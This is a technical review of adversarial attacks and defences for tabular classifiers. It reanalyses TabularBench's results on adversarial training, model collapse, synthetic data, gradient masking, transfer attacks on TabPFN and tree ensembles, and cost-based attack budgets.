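TabularBench states that adversarial training improves robust accuracy in all cases, but its results for 25 combinations of table and model show 18 increases, 2 ties and 5 decreases. Robust accuracy fell for STG on LCLD, CTU and WIDS, for TabNet on LCLD, and for VIME on the malware table, where it went from 95% to 92%.

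The papers also give different figures for the undefended STG on WIDS. The attack study gives 63.8% accuracy under CAA, while TabularBench's main table gives 50.3%. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because TabularBench's detailed results also give 63.8%, and 50.3% is the value for VIME in the neighbouring column. With the lower figure, adversarial training appears to reduce STG's accuracy under CAA by 5 percentage points instead of nearly 19.

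On the malware table, which has 24,222 features, every model kept at least 92% accuracy under CAA, with or without adversarial training. Results from one attack don't justify TabularBench's claim that these models are completely robust, and TabularBench itself recommends the table for testing future attacks. CAA took 16 to 67 minutes per 1,000 rows on this table and 3 minutes or less on the others.

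### How good the defended classifiers are

Accuracy on the attacked class is called recall in other fields, and a model can reach 100% by flagging every row. Its robust accuracy is then also 100%, because no change to a row alters its output. A defended model's usefulness therefore also depends on its false alarm rate, the share of harmless rows it flags.

TabularBench reports overall accuracy, precision (the share of flagged rows that were flagged correctly), recall and ROC AUC for every model. The false alarm rates below are calculated from these figures and the share of each class in the table. AUC does not depend on the model's classification threshold.

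| Table and model | Caught, before | Caught, after | False alarms, before | False alarms, after | AUC, before | AUC, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 94% | 94% | 6% | 8% | 0.981 | 0.974 |
| URL, STG | 93% | 94% | 9% | 22% | 0.973 | 0.949 |
| URL, TabNet | 94% | 99% | 5% | 59% | 0.986 | 0.947 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 70% | 74% | 38% | 45% | 0.717 | 0.711 |
| LCLD, RLN | 69% | 69% | 37% | 39% | 0.719 | 0.716 |
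| LCLD, VIME | 67% | 66% | 36% | 35% | 0.714 | 0.713 |
| LCLD, STG | 66% | 17% | 36% | 6% | 0.709 | 0.679 |
| LCLD, TabNet | 67% | 0% | 35% | 0% | 0.722 | 0.656 |
| WIDS, STG | 78% | 63% | 22% | 10% | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| WIDS, TabNet | 80% | 98% | 22% | 98% | 0.870 | 0.835 |

TabNet's 98.4% clean accuracy on WIDS is uninformative because the model predicts death for 98% of both the patients who died and those who survived. Its overall accuracy is 10.4%. On URL, TabNet resists CAA well partly because it flags 59% of legitimate addresses. STG's 90.0% in the same table is more credible, but its false alarm rate more than doubled.

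Adversarial training worked most convincingly for RLN on LCLD. CAA flipped every bad loan that the undefended model had caught, but only 9.4% of those caught by the defended model. False alarms rose by about 2 points, and the AUC hardly changed. CAA succeeded even less often against the defended TabTransformer, at 4.9%, but false alarms rose more, from 38% to 45% of good loans.

A shifted threshold can also make a sound model look degraded. STG's clean accuracy on WIDS fell from 77.6% to 62.6%, which Simonetto and colleagues describe as a significant degradation, but its AUC was practically unchanged and it raised fewer than half as many false alarms. It predicted death less often, and the deaths it did predict were closer to the decision boundary as a result. This may partly explain why CAA's success rate rose from 17.8% to 27.8%.

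A fairer comparison would set the thresholds to give every model the same false alarm rate before attacking them. The malware study in the previous section did this, measuring evasion at a threshold that flags 2% of harmless software.

### What happens in a collapse

The models that collapsed on LCLD and CTU instead flagged too few cases. The defended STG catches about one bad loan in six. Its accuracy still rose from 65% to 79%, because four fifths of the loans are good and it approves nearly all of them. TabNet approves every loan. On CTU, the published figures imply that TabNet flagged two connections in the test set, one of which was among the set's 407 botnet rows.

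These models still rank rows better than chance, but nearly all their scores lie on one side of the threshold. TabNet's AUC on CTU is 0.978 after adversarial training, so a lower threshold would catch most of the botnet traffic.

Part of the cause is probably how the researchers chose their models. They tuned settings to maximise AUC, which does not depend on the classification threshold, so the selection did not rule out models that put every row in the same class. The training objective can also favour such models. A lender's model that gives every applicant a 20% chance of default has an average loss of 0.50 when a fifth of them default, and no attack can raise it. If the attack pushes the loss of models that distinguish between applicants above 0.50, training will favour the constant prediction. Mądry and colleagues saw a small image network fail in this way.

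Chance in training may also affect these results. TabularBench reports averages over five seeds, but the spread in clean accuracy is zero for every model, so the researchers evidently trained each model once and repeated only the attack. A second training run might change which models collapse, including whether TabNet or STG does.

Collapse is common across the benchmark. TabularBench also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the truth. The MCC is below 0.05 for 42 of the 270 models with detailed results, and 33 of those 42 are TabNets. All 17 models with a robust accuracy of 100% flag every row in the attacked class and have an MCC of 0.01 or less.

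Ranking models by robust accuracy therefore puts the wrong ones first. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), the benchmark's preprint, shows the public leaderboard for STG on CTU as of 12 June 2024. The top entry, an adversarially trained model, has a robust accuracy of 98.3% but a precision of 1.3%, so it raised about 31,000 false alarms to catch 400 botnet rows. The fourth-place entry has a robust accuracy of 95.3% and caught 388 of the 407 botnet rows with about 7 false alarms. The leaderboard also lists precision and MCC beside each score, so a careful reader can spot the difference.

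### Attackers who do not know the rules

*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this work, defined ten scenarios that differ in what the attacker knows about the model, the training data and the validity constraints. TabularBench tests two cases in which the attacker has full access to the model. In one, the attacker also knows the constraints. In the other, the attacker ignores them, and any invalid row counts as a failed attack.

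The choice between these attackers can reverse the verdict on adversarial training. The table shows accuracy on phishing addresses in URL.

| Model | Attack ignores rules, before | Attack ignores rules, after | Attack uses rules, before | Attack uses rules, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 82.5% | 57.8% | 8.9% | 56.7% |
| RLN | 90.1% | 56.6% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| VIME | 53.3% | 72.7% | 49.5% | 69.8% |
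| STG | 59.6% | 90.3% | 58.0% | 90.0% |
| TabNet | 29.9% | 91.9% | 11.0% | 91.8% |

The undefended TabTransformer and RLN models were already weak, but the attack without rules missed most of the valid rows that fooled them. Someone who used only that attack would therefore conclude that adversarial training had made the models much weaker. The attack probably missed those rows because an undefended model is so easy to fool that the search stops at an invalid row. Fooling a defended model takes a longer search and more careful changes, and on URL, which has only 14 relation rules, many of the resulting rows happen to be valid.

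On LCLD, the attack without rules flipped no predictions on any model, defended or not, probably because of the exact formula for the loan instalment. A lender who relied on this test would see no reason to train a defence.

### Adding synthetic data

TabularBench also combines adversarial training with synthetic rows. Each training batch contains equal numbers of real and synthetic rows, and the training attack alters half of the rows in each group. All tests use real rows.

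The synthetic rows come from six methods. Cutmix, the simplest, combines two real rows of the same class, taking a random half of the features from one and the rest from the other. WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN are generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces rows and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. TVAE compresses rows into short codes and learns to produce new rows from such codes. GOGGLE learns a graph of which features depend on which, then generates each feature from its neighbours in the graph.

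The next table shows CAA's success rate against adversarially trained models, calculated from the benchmark's detailed results. It omits TabNet, which collapsed too often to compare, and CTU, where most rates are near zero.

| Table and model | No synthetic data | Cutmix | CTGAN | TVAE | GOGGLE | TableGAN | WGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 39.6% | 52.6% | 29.0% | 34.5% | 41.0% | 54.5% | 38.6% |
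| URL, RLN | 41.0% | 35.5% | 33.4% | 36.5% | 29.6% | 39.2% | 41.4% |
| URL, VIME | 25.3% | 25.4% | 26.5% | 29.3% | 19.8% | 27.3% | 27.5% |
| URL, STG | 4.6% | 43.4% | 15.0% | 16.9% | 8.8% | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 4.9% | 2.1% | 1.3% | 3.2% | 4.9% | 7.2% | 5.6% |
| LCLD, RLN | 9.4% | 19.1% | 26.3% | 4.0% | 52.8% | 30.4% | 39.2% |
| LCLD, VIME | 84.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 14.1% |
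| LCLD, STG | 22.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.7% | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| WIDS, TabTransformer | 15.8% | 15.3% | 12.8% | 10.7% | 11.8% | 14.3% | 14.8% |
| WIDS, RLN | 14.6% | 12.0% | collapsed | 8.3% | 11.7% | 13.0% | 12.9% |
| WIDS, VIME | 27.7% | 19.9% | collapsed | 14.3% | 15.7% | 23.5% | 15.2% |
| WIDS, STG | 27.8% | 22.6% | 13.5% | 11.7% | 16.2% | 17.9% | 25.9% |

The largest gain was for VIME on LCLD, where adding TVAE rows to adversarial training reduced CAA's success rate from 84.1% to 2.5%. The resulting model is still a reasonable classifier. The synthetic rows lowered its AUC from 0.713 to 0.705 and raised its false alarm rate on good loans from 35% to 39%. Synthetic data alone did not give this protection, since CAA flipped the prediction for about 99% of the bad loans caught by a VIME model trained on TVAE rows without adversarial training.

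TVAE lowers the attack success rate in 10 of these 12 cases and gives the lowest rate in 6. On WIDS, it lowers AUC by about 0.01 to 0.02. The other methods are less consistent. For example, GOGGLE gives the best result for RLN on URL and the worst for RLN on LCLD.

TabularBench instead recommends Cutmix for robustness, describing it as the best method in 7 of 20 cases. The detailed results do not support this. Among the adversarially trained models, Cutmix does not give the highest robust accuracy for any of the 20 combinations of table and model, with or without the collapsed models.

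The benchmark also ranks CTGAN best for clean performance. This is true of recall, but recall rises whenever a model flags more rows. For example, the defended STG model trained with CTGAN data catches 83% of bad loans but also rejects about 58% of good ones. Adding CTGAN rows to adversarial training lowered AUC for 14 of the 20 models and raised it for 5.

The paper also claims that synthetic data with standard training can outperform adversarial training on the URL dataset. When each model is compared with its adversarially trained version, this is true only for TabNet trained with synthetic rows from CTGAN or WGAN. Both of those TabNet models flag most legitimate addresses.

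When TabNet collapsed on LCLD with WGAN data, Simonetto and colleagues checked the synthetic rows for faults. They compared the distributions of loan amounts, interest rates and other features, and trained a classifier to separate WGAN's rows from TableGAN's. The classifier did no better than chance. The data were probably not the main cause, because the other four architectures trained on the same WGAN rows without collapsing.

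### Does clean accuracy predict robustness?

Across the LCLD models, the correlation between clean and robust accuracy is 0.15 under standard training and 0.76 under adversarial training. It also rises with adversarial training on the other datasets, from 0.19 to 0.70 on URL, from 0.03 to 0.79 on WIDS and from 0.22 to 1 on CTU. These results may seem to imply that, with adversarial training, picking an accurate model is the way to get a robust one.

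Most of the pattern follows from the fact that robust accuracy equals clean accuracy multiplied by one minus the attack's success rate. Under standard training, CAA flips the prediction on nearly every row for most LCLD models, so robust accuracy is close to zero whatever the clean accuracy. When adversarial training reduces the success rate to a few per cent, the two accuracies are nearly equal, so they rise and fall together.

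A few very poor models also inflate the correlation of 0.76. The published results give that value for 29 of the 35 adversarially trained LCLD models, leaving out the six TabNets whose MCC is zero. Three of the 29 catch fewer than 40% of bad loans before any attack, and without them the correlation is about 0.51. "Clean accuracy" here means recall, so a lender who selected for it would favour models that reject more applicants.

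### Larger budgets and longer attacks

TabularBench attacked the defended models again at L2 budgets of 0.25, 1 and 5, with 5 to 100 gradient iterations and 50 to 1,000 generations of search. For each architecture, it compared the most robust model trained with synthetic data against the one with adversarial training alone. On URL, the models with synthetic data kept their lead under longer attacks for VIME, RLN and TabTransformer. As the budget grew, they also did better for TabNet. STG was the exception, as in the table above.

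The gap is widest for TabNet. With adversarial training alone, its accuracy fell from 91.8% at a budget of 0.5 to 0% at a budget of 5, while the version with synthetic data stayed above 40%. If all 63 columns run from 0 to 1, the longest possible change is about 7.9, so a budget of 5 lets an attacker rewrite much of the row. A model that stays accurate at that budget must rely on features the attacker cannot change, or CAA must be failing at large budgets, as it did for some LCLD models.

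On undefended models, raising the gradient iterations from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy under CAA by at most 3.7 points. Raising the search generations from 100 to 1,000 often lowered it far more, as these figures for URL show.

| Undefended model on URL | 50 generations | 100 generations | 200 generations | 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 9.3% | 8.9% | 7.0% | 3.8% |
| RLN | 11.3% | 10.8% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
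| VIME | 53.8% | 49.5% | 34.7% | 28.5% |
| STG | 64.5% | 58.0% | 48.2% | 43.7% |
| TabNet | 14.0% | 11.0% | 5.9% | 0.3% |

Simonetto and colleagues write that longer searches reduced robust accuracy in only 4 of 20 cases, but their table shows a drop of more than one percentage point between 100 and 1,000 generations in 12 cases. The standard setting of 100 generations therefore overstates the robustness of many models. The error is largest for models that resist the gradient part of CAA, such as those produced by adversarial training, because the attack then depends more on the search.

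### Training against the stronger attack

TabularBench's software lets a defender use CAA in the training loop, but this would be slow. CAA took 83 seconds to attack 1,000 LCLD rows on TabTransformer. At that rate, one pass over all 915,000 training rows would take about 21 hours, and training needs many passes. For RLN, which CAA fools faster, one pass would take about two and a half hours, although the attack would slow down as the model became more robust.

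Ben-Tov and colleagues expect the same difficulty with CaFA, their attack that uses rules mined from the data. They warn that running it on every batch could make adversarial training infeasible, and suggest speeding up or relaxing the step that makes rows valid. CAPGD, the gradient part of CAA, would be faster. At 5 seconds per 1,000 rows, it could attack the whole LCLD training set in about 76 minutes. On small tables, even the full CAA is practical. One pass over URL's roughly 8,600 training rows would take about two and a half minutes against TabTransformer.

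## Tests of whether a low success rate reflects a robust model

An attack can fail because no adversarial row exists within the budget or because the attack didn't find one that does, and the success rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. On a breast cancer table, PGD flipped only 24 of about 139 correct predictions by TabPFN, a pre-trained transformer. Rows built within the same budget to fool a plain logistic regression fooled TabPFN about 90 times.

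### Gradient masking

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine image defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, meaning their gradients were missing or misleading. Attacks adapted to these seven broke six completely and one partly. PGD adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on gradient masking.

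Gradient masking has several causes. Some defences include an operation such as rounding, which has no useful gradient. Others add randomness, so a gradient computed once may be wrong for the next prediction. In very deep computations, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. Tabular models are prone to the rounding problem, because sorting ages into bands or looking up a stored vector for each category also interrupts the gradient. Masking can be unintentional, as it was in the networks trained on FGSM examples.

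### Checks on the attack

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, published a checklist of common mistakes in testing defences. These are the checks most relevant to tabular models:

| Check | Expected result if the attack works |
|---|---|
| Compare FGSM with PGD | PGD succeeds at least as often |
| Double the number of steps | The success rate does not rise |
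| Use ten or more random starts | The success rate hardly changes |
| Increase the budget | The success rate never falls, and reaches 100% with no limit |
| Attack without gradients | This succeeds less often than the gradient attack |
| Transfer rows from a similar model | This succeeds less often than the white-box attack |
| Try 10,000 or more random changes per row | This finds nothing the gradient attack missed |

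A failed check means that the attack needs work, and the cause may be as simple as a poor step size. In several tabular studies, PGD did worse than FGSM because its steps were too short, and the falling curves on BreastCancer also came from a badly chosen step size. Passing every check is still weak evidence that a model is robust, because Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass them all.

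They also advise against testing with FGSM alone, or only with the attack used in training, since the defence may have adapted to it. Running many similar attacks adds little. They recommend counting a row as not robust if any attack changes its predicted class. If one attack flips 30 of 100 correctly classified rows and another flips 30 different ones, robust accuracy on those rows is 40%, whereas testing with either attack alone would give 70%.

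*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack itself by planting adversarial examples in a defended model and checking whether the attack finds them. If it misses them, its low success rate is weak evidence that the model is robust.

Only formal verification, which proves that no permitted change flips a prediction, can settle whether a low success rate reflects a robust model. For logistic regression, the proof takes one line of arithmetic, as the theory section showed. For neural networks, verification is often impractical even at modest sizes. A proof covers only the rows tested, so it does not guarantee robustness for new applicants.

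### TabPFN on synthetic tables

TabPFN takes the labelled training rows as context and does not adjust its weights to them. Scholten compared TabPFN version 2 with logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which places a flat boundary as far as possible from both classes. The comparison used five synthetic tables, each with 5 standardised features and well-separated classes.

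Few attacks succeeded on any model at budgets up to 0.5 standard deviations. At larger budgets, FGSM fooled TabPFN much less often than the linear models, but PGD had similar success rates on all three. FGSM already finds the strongest perturbation within the budget for a linear model, so PGD's extra steps could help only against TabPFN. On one of the five tables, PGD's success rate sometimes fell as the budget grew, so even PGD was missing adversarial rows.

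Scholten then estimated the smallest budget that flips the prediction for each row, using a binary search between 0 and 4. As the number of features rose from 5 to 15 and 25, PGD needed smaller budgets to fool TabPFN. This is partly because the same L-infinity budget permits an L2 change 2.2 times as long with 25 features as with 5. FGSM showed no such trend. The binary search assumes that an attack that fails at one budget will fail at every smaller one. This did not hold on the table where success fell, so some estimated budgets may be too large.

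### The network trained at a budget of 0.1

In another experiment, Scholten compared TabPFN with a small multilayer perceptron and an adversarially trained copy of that perceptron. In each epoch, adversarial training replaced the 500 training rows with versions perturbed with PGD at a budget of 0.1. The tests used budgets of up to 1, and the adversarially trained perceptron did little better than the undefended one.

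This result is weak evidence against adversarial training. On similar tables, attacks rarely succeeded even with a budget of 0.5, so the training rows altered with a budget of 0.1 were probably barely harder than the originals. The training attack was also weak, because ten steps of 0.01 from a random start cannot always reach the worst corner of the box. Most of the test budgets were far larger than the training budget, and adversarial training does not guarantee robustness to such large changes.

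The test would also have missed a modest improvement. With 25 test rows per dataset, each row changes the success rate by 4 percentage points, and a measured rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 30% to 70%. Averaging over several datasets narrows that range, but not enough to rule out a gain of a few points. Scholten suggests the training was too mild or the training set too small.

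Of the three models, TabPFN had the lowest attack success rate under FGSM and the highest under PGD, averaged over all budgets.

### Breast cancer rows built on another model

The Wisconsin Breast Cancer table has 569 tumours and 30 numerical features. Scholten set aside 142 rows for testing and ran PGD for 20 steps with 10 restarts, a much more thorough attack than most in the tabular literature. At a budget of 0.5, the attack flipped 24 of TabPFN's predictions, 94 of logistic regression's and 101 of the SVM's.

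Scholten then gave TabPFN the rows that had fooled the linear models. Of the 94 built on logistic regression, 96.8% also fooled TabPFN. Converting the published transfer rates into numbers of rows allows a direct comparison:

| Budget | Rows flipped by PGD on TabPFN | Rows built on logistic regression that fool TabPFN | Rows built on the SVM that fool TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 37 | 45 |
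| 0.5 | 24 | 91 | 96 |
| 0.75 | 42 | 117 | 120 |
| 1 | 56 | 129 | 129 |

The transferred rows may include the 3 that TabPFN misclassified before any attack. Even without those, the transferred attack flips at least 93 of TabPFN's 139 correct predictions at a budget of 0.5. Its success rate is therefore at least 67%, compared with 17% for the direct attack and 69% for PGD on logistic regression, which almost eliminates TabPFN's apparent advantage over logistic regression.

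Scholten even suggests that TabPFN may be less robust than the linear models, because rows built on TabPFN transfer less well to them than theirs do to TabPFN. At a budget of 0.5, 71% of the TabPFN rows fooled logistic regression, but there were only 24 of these rows, all from an attack that was working badly. The counts support roughly equal robustness. A combined attack on TabPFN might do better than either set of transferred rows alone, which would strengthen Scholten's case.

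More computation did not close the gap between the direct attack and the transferred rows. In a related test, doubling the restarts from 5 to 10 helped more consistently than doubling the steps, but the strongest direct attack still did worse than the transferred rows. Someone who only added steps could easily have concluded that the attack had converged. Scholten does not identify why TabPFN's gradients are so unhelpful.

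At a budget of 0.5, the attacker can move all 30 measurements by half a standard deviation at once, always towards the other class. Some of the altered rows may describe a tumour that really looks more like the other kind, and changing the prediction for those rows would be reasonable.

### Four more tables

Scholten repeated the experiment on four other tables, using FGSM instead of PGD to save computation. The results at a budget of 0.5 are mixed:

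| Table (test rows) | Already misclassified by TabPFN | Flipped by the direct attack | Built on logistic regression and fool TabPFN | Built on the SVM and fool TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (1,151) | about 41 | 479 | 955 of 971 | 961 of 981 |
| Connectionist Bench (52) | 6 | 4 | 38 of 43 | 37 of 42 |
| Ionosphere (88) | 2 | 50 | 61 of 76 | 56 of 76 |
| Haberman's Survival (77) | 23 | 6 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 1 |

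The Wisconsin pattern also appears on Spambase, a table of emails. On Ionosphere, a table of radar signals, the transferred rows succeeded only slightly more often than the direct attack. On Haberman's Survival, too few attacks on the linear models succeeded for the transfer rates to be very informative.

Scholten considers Connectionist Bench, a table of sonar readings, too small for a strong conclusion because so few direct attacks on TabPFN succeeded. This limits conclusions about transfer from TabPFN, but transfer to TabPFN is clear even with 52 rows. The direct attack flipped 4 correct predictions, while rows made by attacking logistic regression flipped at least 32. At a budget of 0.25, however, only half of those rows transferred.

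None of these four results shows that a careful direct attack would fail. FGSM takes only one step, and PGD, which takes several, might have succeeded on many of the rows where FGSM failed.

### Two foundation models under constrained attacks

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, by Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, tested TabPFN and a similar model, TabICL, with the gradient attack CAPGD and CAA, which adds a genetic search to it. The budget was 0.5, and both models used at most 10,000 training rows as context.

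The next table gives accuracy on the attacked class only. The last column gives accuracy on the most damaging set of rows built by running CAA on a different model, which is named in brackets.

| Table and model | Clean | CAPGD | CAA | Best transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, TabPFN | 59.7% | 22.4% | 9.0% | 9.9% (VIME) |
| LCLD, TabICL | 59.6% | 18.5% | 10.2% | 8.8% (VIME) |
| URL, TabPFN | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% | 62.5% (XGBoost) |
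| URL, TabICL | 96.7% | 82.9% | 20.2% | 17.5% (RLN) |
| WIDS, TabPFN | 70.7% | 49.2% | 30.8% | 46.2% (TabICL) |
| WIDS, TabICL | 75.5% | 38.2% | 30.5% | 56.4% (TabTransformer) |

TabICL on URL shows the clearest sign of gradient masking. The gradient attack flipped only 14% of the phishing addresses that the model had caught, while adversarial rows built against RLN, an ordinary neural network, flipped 82% when transferred to TabICL. The transferred rows also succeeded more often than the full CAA attack run directly on TabICL. The table's CAA figures come from 100 generations, too few for the search to finish. On URL, accuracy under CAA more than halved for both models between 50 and 200 generations.

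Transfer attacks were much weaker on WIDS, and against TabPFN on URL. A failed transfer attack is therefore no better evidence of robustness than a failed gradient attack.

For these models, white-box access includes the context rows. Djilani and colleagues also built attacks on a copy of TabPFN that had only a tenth of the target's context. On WIDS, the target's accuracy under these attacks was 36.9%, close to the 30.8% under attacks built with the exact context. On LCLD, it was 46.0%, compared with 9.2%. Keeping the context rows secret would have given a lender some protection against this attack, but not against the adversarial rows built on VIME.

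### Changing the context instead of the weights

Djilani and colleagues tried two defences. Adversarial fine-tuning updates the model's weights on attacked rows, as ordinary adversarial training does. Adversarial in-context learning leaves the weights alone and changes the context:

1. Split the context rows into five parts.
2. Attack the rows in one part, while the other parts serve as context.
3. Put the altered rows back into the context with their original labels.
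4. Repeat for the other parts, for up to 20 passes.

Each attack starts again from the unaltered rows, so no context row moves by more than the defence budget of 0.3. The model then has altered rows with correct labels in its context whenever it makes a prediction.

The table shows accuracy under CAA at a budget of 0.5. The column headings name the attack used in the defence.

| Table and model | Undefended | Fine-tuning, CAA | New context, CAA | New context, CAPGD |
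|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, TabPFN | 9.0% | 12.0% | 41.2% | 14.7% |
| LCLD, TabICL | 10.2% | 20.4% | 39.6% | 20.8% |
| URL, TabPFN | 25.2% | 31.2% | 69.4% | 25.9% |
| URL, TabICL | 20.2% | 22.6% | 75.6% | 31.0% |
| WIDS, TabPFN | 30.8% | 31.1% | 51.5% | 42.5% |
| WIDS, TabICL | 30.5% | 32.2% | 54.7% | 50.3% |

Changing the context with CAA cut the attack's success rate from 56–85% to 22–34%. Clean performance barely changed (TabPFN's ROC AUC on LCLD fell from 0.712 to 0.710, for example), so these models did not collapse as some adversarially trained networks did. The best adversarially trained networks still did better, such as RLN on LCLD, where CAA succeeded on about 10% of the bad loans that the model caught.

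Fine-tuning helped much less, and with a weaker gradient attack it could reduce robustness. On WIDS, it halved TabICL's accuracy under CAA, to 14.8%. Djilani and colleagues argue that these models depend more on their context than on their weights when applied to a new table. The training also used a learning rate of only one in a million, so a longer run might give a different result.

The last column shows why the attack used in training is a poor test of robustness. On URL, TabPFN with a context altered by CAPGD kept 94.7% accuracy under CAPGD, which looks like an almost perfect defence. Under CAA it kept 25.9%, almost the same as with no defence.

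The same doubt applies to the stronger version of the defence, because the main results test it only with CAPGD and CAA. Adversarial rows built on RLN fooled the undefended TabICL more often than CAA did, so they would be an obvious next test.

### Attacking tree ensembles

Tree ensembles have no useful gradient, so an attacker has to find out which thresholds matter.

The loan applicant from the theory section has an income of 60,000 dollars, debts of 22,500 dollars and 8 years in the job. A hypothetical lender scores applicants with three small trees, each of which adds or subtracts 1, and rejects anyone with a positive total. The first tree subtracts 1 if income is above 68,000 dollars, the second if debt is 20,000 dollars or less, and the third if the applicant has been in the job for more than 10 years. The applicant scores 3. Crossing one threshold lowers the score only to 1, so the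 applicant must cross two to avoid rejection.

The attack in Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, searches over the trees' outputs instead of the features. It starts from a row that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original, changing one tree's output at a time. In this example, it could start with an accepted application that passes all three tests. For the nearest such row to the applicant, the largest change is 0.10 on the min-max scale, in tenure. Returning the tenure tree to its original output gives a score of −1, so the lender still accepts, and the largest change falls to 0.08. No further switch works, so the attack stops with an income just over 68,000 dollars and a debt of 20,000.

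Three trees give only eight combinations of answers, and checking them all proves that no change smaller than 0.08 would succeed. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of trees, and finding the smallest change is NP-complete in general. Integer programming can still solve many cases. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) explains that the solver either returns the smallest successful change or proves that none exists. It can take up to an hour per row, which is too slow for adversarial training.

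An exact method finds the smallest change that fools a model, so it can be used to measure how far other attacks fall short. On an ensemble that classifies handwritten digits, the exact method took 375 seconds per image. Zhang and colleagues' search took 0.24 seconds but found changes about twice as large as necessary. HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted class, found changes more than eight times as large as necessary, so anyone relying on it would greatly overestimate the model's robustness.

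Rajhans and Khawarev found an even larger error on phishing data. ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient by nudging each feature, left XGBoost with an average accuracy of 98% over budgets up to 0.3 standard deviations, almost the same as its clean accuracy. Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss, left it with 36%. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps changed nothing. It would have passed the check for convergence while missing most of the adversarial rows. (Many of the features in this table take only two or three values, so some of Square Attack's rows could not describe a real web address.)

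### Transfer between trees and networks

An attacker can also get around a model's missing gradients by crafting adversarial rows against a neural network. In *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025) tested this on data from electric-vehicle charging stations. Their detectors use six features of each charging session to look for anomalies such as faults and electricity theft. The attacker knows the data but not the detector, so they train a small substitute network and attack that. The attack changes only continuous features and keeps them within valid ranges.

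The table shows the share of anomalies that each detector caught when PGD had altered them against the substitute network.

| Detector | No attack | ε = 0.11 | ε = 0.31 | ε = 0.91 | Share of detections lost at 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (trees) | 92.1% | 83.6% | 68.5% | 50.7% | 26% |
| LightGBM (trees) | 89.2% | 81.3% | 65.6% | 47.9% | 26% |
| Random forest | 91.0% | 83.3% | 68.2% | 49.9% | 25% |
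| XGBoost (trees) | 90.8% | 83.4% | 68.8% | 50.4% | 24% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 92.7% | 89.0% | 79.0% | 61.8% | 15% |
| Deeper neural network | 72.5% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 49.7% | 17% |

Adversarial rows crafted against a neural network fooled the tree ensembles more often than they fooled other networks. The same was true on a second dataset of air-quality and temperature sensor readings, but that comparison is less informative because the two networks caught only 58% and 48% of anomalies before any attack.

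Meskini and colleagues also report success rates below 9% for the charging data, but these do not follow from their own formula. At the largest budget, CatBoost missed 49% of the altered anomalies, yet the reported rate is 7.6%. The detection rates above are more reliable, but even they may overstate the harm, because the anomalies were ordinary charging sessions with random changes added. An attack that happened to undo those changes would produce a normal session, which the detector would be right not to flag.

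The charging study did not test transfer from trees to networks, but Djilani and colleagues tested both directions. On LCLD, rows built on the VIME network cut a random forest's accuracy on bad loans from 64.6% to 6.5%, while rows built on the forest cut VIME's only from 67.1% to 53.4%. A direct search attack on the forest left its accuracy at 27.5%, so the rows transferred from VIME fooled it more often. On URL, transfer was weaker in both directions, and the forest and VIME each kept at least 80% accuracy.

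FGSM can beat PGD in a transfer attack without anything being wrong. In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) attacked a random forest that detects malware from 30 features, using gradients from a neural network trained to copy the forest's predictions. At a budget of 0.15 standard deviations, the forest misclassified 52.9% of FGSM rows and 43.7% of PGD rows. It misclassified 11.8% of rows before the attack, so the success rates on rows it originally classified correctly are about 47% and 36%.

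Alevcan and colleagues conclude that PGD fits its changes too closely to the substitute network. But part of the gap between PGD and FGSM arises because PGD left some features short of the edge of the box, which made its changes only 78% as long as FGSM's. Interpolating between the published budgets to compare changes of equal length reduces the gap from 9 percentage points to about 4.

The substitute model can be simple. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), adversarial rows crafted against logistic regression fooled traffic detectors based on large language models 50.5% of the time on average, compared with 50.1% for rows crafted against XGBoost. Logistic regression trains in seconds, and FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation for it within an L∞ bound, so a transfer test from a linear model is one of the quickest checks for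 any tabular classifier.

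## Studies of attack costs, engineered features and fraud or malware systems

Real attackers pay for each change they make, and many can alter only the raw record from which a system computes its features. Adversarial training has still helped in tests that apply these limits to card payments, home loans and malware. How much it helps depends on whether the defender has correctly guessed what attackers can change and how much they will spend. Most of these tests used search attacks, and there is little evidence that anyone has used gradients to attack a deployed tabular model.

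### Budgets in dollars

In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) give each change to the input a price and cap the total. For card payments, they estimate $0.10 to disguise the device, $0.20 for a new email domain and $20 for a different type of card, roughly the darknet market price. An ordinary L-infinity budget treats a new email address and a new credit card as changes of the same size.

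Prices need not rise in a straight line. An applicant can raise a credit score by "piggybacking", which means paying someone with a good record to share it. Kireev and colleagues assume that each deal costs $10,000 and moves the score halfway to its maximum of 1. Raising a score from x to x′ then costs

10,000 × log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′))

so going from 0.6 to 0.9 takes two deals and costs $20,000.

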